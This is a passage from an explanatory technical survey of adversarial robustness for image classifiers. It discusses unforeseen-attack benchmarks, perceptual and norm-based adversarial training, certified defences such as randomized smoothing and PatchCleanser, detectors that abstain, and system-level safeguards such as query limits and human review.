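| Digit model with a certificate | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |

The certificate in the last row proves that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can succeed at most 5.8% of the time. The generated digits don't contradict it, because they aren't slightly altered versions of existing pictures. The two columns measure different things. The last column gives the share of misclassified pictures that people read as the intended digit, not the share of searches that succeeded.

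The generated digits were recognisable but not always convincing. When workers were shown one real and one generated digit, they identified the generated one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two digit networks without adversarial training correctly classified 93% and 95% of the pictures that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' model, so an attacker without access to the target model or a close copy of it would do much worse.

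Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, retrained the generator itself to produce misleading pictures. Judging by the workers' labels, 80% of its pictures fooled a digit classifier with certified robustness, compared with 90% for an undefended one.

They also tested whether training on such pictures would help. In each round they tuned a fresh copy of the generator to fool the classifier, added 80,000 of its pictures to the training data, and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. The next copy then produced new kinds of picture that fooled it. The share of pictures that fooled the classifier climbed above 80% in each of the early rounds, and the pattern was the same after 30 rounds.

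### Testing on withheld attacks

A test of generalisation has to keep some attacks out of both training and any tuning of the defence's settings, and those attacks should differ in kind from the ones used in training. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) tests networks that repair attacked images. Only one of its seven attacks, DeepFool, was absent from training. DeepFool also uses gradients to find small pixel changes, so good results against it are weak evidence of protection against random lines or altered backgrounds.

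Results also depend on attack strength, because a weak attack makes every model look robust and one that is too strong destroys the image. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) therefore runs nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest checking whether a model seems more robust when the attacker has strictly more freedom. If it does, the evaluation is incomplete, since the freer attacker could have used any attack available to the more restricted one.

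Researchers combine results from different attacks in two main ways. They average the model's accuracy across the attacks, or they compute its union accuracy, the share of pictures it gets right under every attack. If a model gets one of two pictures right only under attack A and the other only under attack B, its average accuracy is 50% and its union accuracy is zero. The average suits a defender who faces many attackers with one method each, while union accuracy is the better guide if a single attacker can try every method.

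### Snow, glitches and wood grain

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark of withheld attacks called ImageNet-UA. Its 2023 revision contains 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Eight count towards the main score, and developers can use the other eleven to tune their defences. The eight are:

- **JPEG** alters the compressed form of the image.
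- **Elastic** warps the image. This is the one attack adapted from earlier work.
- **Wood** overlays rings like wood grain.
- **Glitch** shifts the colours sideways within horizontal bands.
- **Kaleidoscope** overlays coloured polygons.
- **Pixel** makes parts of the image blocky.
- **Snow** adds snowflakes.
- **Gabor** covers parts of the image with patterned noise.

Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that takes an image x and a list of settings δ, such as the brightness of each snowflake. PGD searches for the most damaging settings within a limit ε. The norm bounds only the settings, so the pixels can change a lot.

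The benchmark's score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is the model's average accuracy over the eight attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) × Σ Acc(A, ε_A),

where ε_A is a medium strength chosen for each attack. An earlier version of the benchmark, with fewer attacks, used a different score for each attack, Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ).

Here ATA is the accuracy that adversarial training against A can reach at strength εₖ. If a model gets 20% right at every strength, and training on the attack would give 40%, its UAR is 50. By this measure, training harder against one attack can reduce robustness to others. When the l_infinity limit in training rose from 8/255 to 16/255, the UAR for l_infinity attacks rose from 82.6 to 89.1, but the average for six other attacks fell from 42.2 to 37.5.

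People can still recognise most of the attacked pictures. In a multiple-choice test, the majority of four raters was right for 95% of untouched pictures and 91% of attacked ones. Glitch was the hardest, at 80%. Models did far worse:

| Model | Untouched images | l_infinity attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, l_infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
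| ResNet-50, l_2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, l_infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Training against norm-bounded attacks gives some protection against these attacks too. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best norm-based defences seemed not to generalise to other threat models, which now looks too strong. But the benefit varies widely by attack: the ResNet-50 with l_2 training had 39.7% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 0.3% under Kaleidoscope.

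DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on unlabelled images, had the highest UA2 score in the table, 27.7%, without any adversarial training. That figure may be too high, because the eight attacks behind UA2 rely on plain PGD. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain PGD with a combination of stronger attacks at the same 4/255 limit, DINOv2's l_infinity accuracy fell from 15.3% to zero, while the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with l_infinity training fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed methods often make robustness tests unreliable, and introduces a benchmark for comparing gradient attacks.

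Some methods improved on norm training without further reducing accuracy on untouched images. One of them, PixMix, blends training images with other pictures. On a version of the benchmark that uses the small CIFAR-10 photographs, adding PixMix to l_infinity training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on untouched images from 89.3% to 91.4%. Training with an l_2 limit of 0.5 on a set of generated images about a thousand times larger than CIFAR-10 gave a UA2 of 51.2% and an accuracy of 95.2% on untouched images.

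### Training within a perceptual limit

A developer can also train against a broader set of changes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaced the norm limit with a limit on LPIPS, the learned distance that compares two images by a network's internal features. Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attack may use any altered image x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where x is the original image and d is the LPIPS distance.

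PGD can't easily enforce this limit, because there is no simple way to move an image back inside it. The training software therefore maximises

classification loss − λ × max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. To save time, the software uses a fast version of this attack that sometimes exceeds the limit, which is acceptable in training but not in a test. The distance can be computed with a separate network, such as AlexNet, or with the classifier being trained, in which case the limit changes as the classifier learns.

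Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgement by showing people an original and an altered image, one after the other for a second each. Across different attacks and strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This result is based on averages over groups of images, so it doesn't show that the distance is reliable for a single image.

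They then tested the models on attacks that perceptual training had not used. For CIFAR-10, these were l_infinity changes of 8/255, l_2 changes of 1, warping and recolouring.

| Training | Untouched | l_infinity | l_2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
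| All four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, with AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The last column shows union accuracy. Training in the third row used whichever of the four attacks caused the highest loss on each image. Perceptual training used none of the four attacks and still produced higher union accuracy, but the resulting model classified far fewer unaltered images correctly.

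A test on 100 ImageNet classes added JPEG as a fifth attack. Perceptual training reached a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for l_2 training and 0.5% for l_infinity training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for l_2 training and 89.1% for ordinary training.

Whether these attacks were unforeseen is disputable. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the LPIPS attack was stronger than any of the test attacks and covered much of what those attacks could do. Laidlaw and colleagues' results support this, since nearly every image vulnerable to l_2 changes or warping was also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack. When they tested the models on a slower, stronger LPIPS attack, accuracy was at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet classes.

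ImageNet-UA is a harder test because its designers chose the attacks independently of perceptual training. On the same 100 classes, Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 26.2% for perceptual training. For the best norm-trained model, they give 22.6% in one place and 25.0% in another. With either figure, perceptual training's advantage is much smaller than in the original tests.

### When robustness carries over

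Dai and colleagues use "unforeseen" only for an attacker who can make every change the training attack could make, and more. They call the training attack's set of changes the source, S, and the attacker's larger set the target, T. They ask how much higher a model's loss can be under T than under S.

Their answer depends on the model's features, the numbers h(x) that it computes from an image before its final classification step. The variation of h over a set of changes N is

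V(h, N) = the average over images x of the maximum of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, for x₁ and x₂ in N(x).

N(x) contains every version of x that the attacker may produce. Both the worst source input and the worst target input for an image lie in T(x), so their features can differ by no more than the maximum over that set. If the final step magnifies a difference in features by at most σ, and the loss magnifies the result by at most ρ, then

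loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T).

The developer doesn't know T, so can't measure V(h, T). The bound is useful only if some expansion function s limits variation over the target based on variation over the source: V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)).

Suppose a model has one input and one feature, h(x) = 3x. If the source attack can change the input by 0.1 in either direction, the feature can vary by 0.6. If the target attack can change it by 0.2, the feature can vary by 1.2. For any straight-line feature, the target variation is twice the source variation, so s(v) = 2v. Reducing the slope from 3 to 1.5 halves both variations, and the developer can do this without knowing the target attack.

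Unlike a straight line, a neural network could be flat everywhere the training attack reached and jump just outside. If the source allows no changes at all, the source variation is always zero and places no limit on the target variation. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for a class of linear features with l_p attacks, but they don't know whether one exists for neural networks in general. When they measured several hundred saved versions of a small network, a straight line with a fairly low slope bounded all the results. Those measurements compared only l_2 and l_infinity limits, so they don't extend to warping or snow.

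The theory suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training. For each image, variation regularisation minimises

the maximum loss over S(x) + λ × the maximum of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ over pairs in S(x).

Dai and colleagues tested the resulting models on CIFAR-10 against the source attack and against l_infinity changes of 12/255, l_2 changes of 1, warping and recolouring. Each cell shows accuracy without and with the penalty.

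| Network and source attack | Untouched | Source attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, l_infinity at 8/255 | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| WRN-28-10, l_infinity at 8/255 | 85.9% → 72.7% | 49.9% → 49.9% | 1.1% → 14.7% |
| ResNet-18, l_2 at 0.5 | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |

The source column barely changes, so someone who tested only on the training attack would see lower ordinary accuracy and almost no improvement against that attack. Most of the gain in the last column comes from attacks that the training never used. Even with the penalty, an attacker who could choose among these methods would defeat the models on at least 85% of images.

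When Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual training, accuracy under the strong LPIPS attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, with no loss on untouched images. Kaufmann and colleagues found a smaller gain on ImageNet-UA's 100 classes, from 26.2% to 29.5%, and accuracy on untouched images fell from 75.0% to 69.4%.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be quite loose, so it is a weak guide to how a particular model will perform.

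### Adding new attacks as they appear

A defender who can't anticipate every attack can instead retrain when a new one appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) examines this approach with l_2 changes, warping, l_infinity changes and recolouring.

A model trained only on l_2 attacks classified 84% of images correctly under those attacks but 3.2% under all four attacks. Adding a regularisation term raised the 3.2% to 18.0% and lowered accuracy on untouched images by less than half a percentage point. The term therefore gives some protection against the other attacks before the defender has seen them.

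Adding another attack to training can make a model weaker against attacks it was not trained on. Training a new model on both l_2 changes and warping raised accuracy under warping from 10.7% to 77.6%, but accuracy under recolouring, which was not in its training, fell from 49.2% to 27.6%.

Retraining from scratch took about 3.5 hours. Fine-tuning an existing model took 0.4 hours and reached 67.5% accuracy under warping and 78.6% under l_2 changes. For a defender already under attack, the faster update may be worth losing ten points of accuracy. But someone still has to notice the new attack and collect or reproduce examples of it, and Dunn and colleagues' experiment shows that an attacker may then change methods again.

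### Is norm training worth it for its side effects?

The best argument for norm training is that it is simple and well tested, and protects against attacks other than the one used in training. In the ResNet-50 results, l_2 training raised UA2 from 1.6% to 13.9%, although the eight attacks look nothing like small pixel changes. A developer who has no idea what attackers will do might use norm training as a simple precaution.

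Training against l_2 attacks lowers accuracy on untouched images by 20 percentage points, from 76.1% to 56.1%. By the break-even formula used earlier for adversarial logit pairing, the l_2-trained model would make fewer errors overall only if the eight withheld attacks accounted for more than 20.0 / (20.0 + 12.3), or about 62%, of all inputs. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, that threshold falls to about 14%.

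The calculation also assumes attackers who use gradients to find the worst snowflakes or polygons. Many real attackers would just add some. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks with random settings as well, and the order reversed:

| ResNet-50 training | Random settings | Optimised settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| l_infinity at 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| l_2 at 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
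| Ordinary, with AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |

Against crude attacks, the norm-trained models did worse than the ordinary one, probably because they were already less accurate on unaltered images. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, did better than ordinary training in both columns. Norm training is therefore most useful when attackers can compute gradients, or approximate them using a similar model, and when the system can tolerate more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

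None of these scores estimates the chance that a model will withstand the next attack. The eight attacks in UA2 are not a random sample of what attackers might do; researchers chose them partly because gradients could optimise them and because they worked on models of different sizes. Adding more attacks to a benchmark makes it harder for a defence to do well by luck, but an attacker can still look for whatever the benchmark left out. Mądry and colleagues' digit model had survived many attacks within the limits it was designed for, but Gilmer and colleagues fooled it by drawing a line across the picture.

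## What guarantees and system safeguards are possible without a norm bound?

Unlike testing against more attacks, a certificate can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they belong to the set of alterations that the proof covers. That set can be something other than a norm ball, such as every rotation of a photograph by up to 30 degrees, or every picture made by overwriting one small square. But someone has to define it exactly, and nobody has done so for "every picture a guard would accept as ordinary" or "every message that carries an advertisement".

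Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. No attack within the set can push accuracy below this share, so it is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy under attack is only an upper bound.

### Smoothing over brightness and rotation

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. The standard version adds noise to the pixels and gives a guarantee within an l_2 ball. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead varies the settings of a transformation, such as the amount of brightening. They assume the attacker applies a known transformation with any setting within a fixed range.

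For brightness, the software draws random shifts from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Brightening a picture by a and then by b is the same as brightening it once by a + b. An attacker who brightens the picture beforehand therefore only moves the centre of the bell curve. The old and new curves overlap, which limits how many votes can change. If the correct label's share of the votes was p, then after a shift of a it is at least

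Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. Suppose p is 90% and both a and σ are 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The share can then fall to Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, which is still a majority. The attacker would need a shift of more than 0.51 to have any chance of changing the label. In practice, the software estimates p from 100,000 random copies and accepts a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong.

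Rotation is harder because the software has to estimate new pixel values each time it turns the picture, so two turns of 15 degrees don't give quite the same picture as one turn of 30. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the picture to many sample angles and use ordinary pixel noise to certify a small l_2 ball around each result. They then bound how fast the pixels can change as the picture turns, which proves that the picture at every angle in between falls inside one of the balls.

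The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs. Without a defence, the ordinary model got 74.4% of the untouched photographs right.

| Alteration | Certified | Smoothed model, attacked | Ordinary model, attacked | Smoothed model, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% | 72.2% |
| Rotation, up to 30° either way | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
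| Scaling, up to 30% either way | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% |

The brightness defence works well. It lowers ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points, and its certified accuracy nearly matches its accuracy under attack. The rotation and scaling defences lower ordinary accuracy much more, and the user mainly gets a proof in return. Against the attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed model did no better than the ordinary one on rotation and worse on scaling. Certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per photograph.

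Many simple changes fall outside these sets. A sign photographed from the side is distorted by perspective, which flat rotation doesn't cover. The brightness proof also doesn't cover clipping, where a pixel brightened past white is stored as white. On ImageNet photographs with severe fog, snow and similar damage, a model smoothed over blur, brightness, contrast and position got 21.9% right. An ordinary model got 18.3%, and AugMix, which offers no useful certificate, got 25.7%.

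Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, try to avoid specifying the transformation in advance. They find the 500 pictures in a dataset nearest to the input and add noise along the directions in which those pictures vary. At one noise setting, this gave 92% certified accuracy at recognising smiles in 100 face photographs, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two methods.

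Their certificate is meant for natural variation, but an attacker can change a picture in other ways. The proof also bases the shape of the noise on the original picture, but a system under attack receives only the altered one. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) instead averages a classifier's answers over computer-generated views of a radar target. This method withstood the tested attacks better than noise smoothing did, but it required more computation, and the tests give only an upper bound on its robustness.

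### Covering up a patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies classifiers against an attacker who can put anything inside one square, anywhere in the picture. It assumes that the defender knows the square's maximum size and that the rest of the picture stays the same.

The defence covers parts of the picture with blank masks, arranged so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. In a row of six pixels with a patch two pixels wide, three-pixel masks starting at pixels 1, 3 and 4 are enough. For a 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224 photograph, PatchCleanser uses 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. It then takes three steps:

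1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add every possible second mask. If all the new answers match it, return that label.
3. If no minority answer passes, return the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the original picture correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. If it does, the mask that hides the patch gives the right label in step 1, so the masks can't all produce the same wrong label. A wrong minority label fails step 2 because one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the right label. If the wrong label has the majority, the right one is in the minority and passes step 2, because once the first mask hides the patch, every second mask also gives the right label.

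With a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of untouched ImageNet photographs, 0.9 percentage points below the undefended network. It certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture and took about 0.67 seconds per photograph. A faster version took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3%.

The guarantee does not cover two stickers, even if their combined area is no larger than that of the permitted one. Xiang and colleagues can handle this case by adding more masks, but on a sample of 500 photographs, certified accuracy fell from 63.2% for one square covering 2% of the image to 45.8% for two squares covering 1% each. A coloured light over the whole scene would violate the assumption that the attack is confined to a small area. An attacker who can choose the original photograph can also look for one among the 38% without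 a certificate.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic sign images with normally trained networks. A mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, and without them a limit of 30 looks like a limit of 80. With one network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images.

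Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the defence's masks, which raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%. With their better network, accuracy on untouched images under the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They used only digital patches, so the tests don't show how well the defence works against a printed sticker, which may cast a shadow outside its edges.

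*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, placed so that six masks cover each possible patch position. It reports 75.5% certified accuracy for the 2% patch on ImageNet, but its theorems cover only the placement of the masks and don't prove that the vote produces the right label. When the answers disagree, CertMask returns a label that exactly six masks produced, or the majority label if there isn't one. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give the right label, but the attacker's patch leaves one more masked picture correctly classified and turns all the others to the same wrong label. The right label then has seven votes instead of exactly six, so the wrong label wins by majority. A certificate should rule this out, so the 75.5% is not yet comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The single round may not save time either, because the paper's formula gives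 1,176 masks for these settings, compared with at most 666 single masks and pairs for PatchCleanser.

### Does an l_2 limit already cover stickers?

Patches would not need special sets if an ordinary norm bound already included them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, write that l_2 "already covers many security-relevant adversarial threats", including stickers on traffic signs and low-energy patches. This is true in the sense that every change to a picture has some l_2 size, but a particular limit covers a sticker only if the l_2 size of the change it makes is within that limit.

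The largest l_2 limit in their ImageNet tests is 1.0. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which already exceeds the limit. PatchCleanser's 32-by-32 patch contains 3,072 colour values and can reach a distance of √3072, or about 55. To stay within 1.0, a patch that size could change each value by an average of less than five brightness steps out of 255, so it would be very faint.

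Raising the limit to 55 would include the patch, but it would also let the attacker change every value in the photograph by about 36 steps, more than four times the usual l_infinity limit. Even at a limit of 1.0, the detectors that Zhang and colleagues propose rejected over half of the untouched photographs with one standard network and about a quarter with another. Their guarantee is useful against faint changes, but it does not cover changes that exceed the stated limit, such as ordinary stickers.

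### Refusing to answer

Zhang and colleagues' detectors reject suspicious inputs (called abstention) rather than try to recover the right label. The system then falls back on something else, such as a human reviewer, a second proof of identity or, for a car, a safe stop.

Their method relies on the margin, the gap between a network's highest score and its second-highest. A small change can push a picture only slightly past the boundary between two labels, so a successful attack should leave a narrow margin. If a change of size 1 can move the network's scores by at most L, then

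margin after attack ≤ √2 × L × ε − margin before attack,

where ε is the l_2 limit. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the margin after an attack is at most 0.42, and the defender can refuse everything below that. On a network built to guarantee L = 1, this caught every successful attack within the limit on CIFAR-10, but it also refused 31.5% of untouched pictures. For ordinary networks nobody knows a useful value of L, so the detectors estimate it near each input, and the guarantee then covers only some attacks.

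An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a wrong answer with a wide margin. On ImageNet, at a limit of 0.1, this strategy reduced the simpler detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 87.4%. The share of successful attacks with a formal guarantee fell from 20.4% to 2.8%, although a slower way of estimating L raised it to 89.1%. The detector was still useful, since only 1.8% of attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

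An out-of-distribution detector refuses inputs that are unlike the training data. A simple version turns each input into features, measures the distance to the nearest training examples and refuses the input if that distance exceeds a threshold. The defender might set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary inputs exceed it. This could stop someone from unlocking a phone with a pattern that looks nothing like a face. It would do little against spam padded with common business words, because the words are all familiar. It would also refuse some harmless inputs that are new.

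If the detector gives an input x the score s(x) and refuses scores above t, an attacker with access to both models can minimise

classification loss + λ × max(0, s(x) − t),

where the loss is low when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and λ sets how much the detector counts. Gradients then lead towards inputs that fool both models. The detector for altered speech recordings, whose detection rate fell from 93% to 69%, shows how much protection this can remove.

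Some attackers want the system to withhold a prediction. Xiang and colleagues point out that an earlier masking defence only raises an alarm, and that an attacker can trigger this alarm every time. That is a serious problem for a car with no human driver to take over. If the car responds by stopping, an attacker can block a road by setting off the alarm.

### A million uploads

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a site receives a million uploads, of which 1,000 are prohibited. Its detector catches 95% of the prohibited uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

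| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prohibited uploads | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 permitted uploads | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, about 9%. If the site blocked every flagged upload, it would wrongly block more than ten for each one it rightly blocked. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. One of Zhang and colleagues' detectors had a 9.4% false-alarm rate on ImageNet at its smallest limit. At that rate, the site would wrongly flag about 94,000 uploads.

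The same detector may be good enough for choosing which uploads people should review. At one minute per upload, reviewing the 10,940 flagged uploads would take about 182 hours, while reviewing all one million would take almost 17,000. If attackers learned to evade the detector and its detection rate fell to 69%, reviewers would have nearly as much work but would find only 690 prohibited uploads.

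### Safeguards outside the model

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the system does with it. A voice assistant can play a song without asking, but it should ask for confirmation on a screen before sending money. A bank can also hold an unusual transfer for a day and notify the customer by another route, so that an attacker who fools the model still has to keep the customer from noticing. These measures work best for rare, important actions, since people get used to frequent requests.

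Independent evidence comes from something the attacker's alteration doesn't affect. Rewording a spam message doesn't change the site its link leads to, and cropping a film doesn't change its soundtrack. The attacker may be able to alter this evidence too, but that takes extra work and may spoil the attack; for example, a film with a badly distorted soundtrack is less worth watching.

Query limits make it harder for an attacker to learn from the system by trial and error. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts succeed at least once 87% of the time, and five attempts only 10% of the time. But if the limit is five attempts per account, an attacker with ten accounts gets 50 attempts and a 64% chance. The limit therefore has to apply to something harder to replace than an account, such as a verified phone number or a payment card. Query limits give little protection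 against an attack that was perfected on a similar model and needs to be submitted only once.

Human review helps when a person can see what the model missed, such as a licence plate that software misread. It helps less when the reviewer relies on the model for the facts or sees only the frames the model selected. Reviewers can also become careless when 91% of the flags they see are false.

Appeals can correct some wrongful blocks, but they don't reveal attacks that got through. If 20% of the 9,990 people with wrongly flagged uploads appealed, and reviewers upheld 90% of the appeals, the site would restore about 1,800 uploads and leave roughly 8,200 blocked. A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter makes few mistakes, especially if appealing is slow or people don't know that they can.

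### When checks fail together

Suppose a site adds a second detector that also misses 5% of prohibited uploads, and flags anything that either detector catches. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of prohibited uploads, which is two or three out of 1,000. The correct calculation is

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A missed.

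If B misses 60% of the 50 prohibited uploads that A missed, 30 get through, twelve times as many as if B missed only 5% of them. Testing each detector separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because B's overall miss rate can still be 5%. Using both detectors also causes more false alarms, up to twice as many if the two rarely make the same mistake.

Detectors often share weaknesses because developers train them on the same data or build them on the same public network. Two phishing detectors that look for logos will both miss a page without one. Attackers make this worse by searching for inputs that pass every check, and an attack on one model may transfer to another. Combining a camera with other sensors fails in the same way when one object can deceive them all.

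Defenders should therefore test the whole system against attacks designed for the whole system, and measure how often later checks catch attacks that earlier ones miss. Two very different checks with modest accuracy may protect better than two highly accurate ones that fail on the same inputs.

### What a defence claim should state

The claim that a system "detects 95% of attacks" is almost meaningless unless the reader knows which attacks, by whom and at what cost. The table lists what a claim needs to include, with PatchCleanser's ImageNet result and a hypothetical filter for pirated films as examples.

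| What to state | PatchCleanser | Film filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Cause any wrong label | Keep a registered film online for a day |
| Permitted actions | Overwrite one square of up to 2% of the picture | Make any edit that leaves the film watchable |
| Starting point | A test photograph the attacker didn't choose | Any registered film the attacker likes |
| Knowledge | Everything about the model and defence | Whether each upload stays online |
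| Number of attempts | Unlimited | Five per verified person |
| Cost of errors | All mistakes count equally | Lost sales for each missed film, and a day's delay for each innocent upload |

PatchCleanser's guarantee holds however many times an attacker tries, because its proof covers every possible patch. Nobody can currently prove a similar claim for the film filter, because "watchable" has no exact definition. Its developers would instead have to hire people to attack it, have viewers judge the results, and report how many films got through within five attempts.

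A claim about a detector should include the consequences of its errors, because a detector that refuses every input catches every attack. Zhang and colleagues note that such a detector would satisfy their own definition of certified detection. Reporting the false-alarm rate would expose it, but the operator also needs to know how many innocent inputs the system will receive and what happens to the people whose inputs it refuses.
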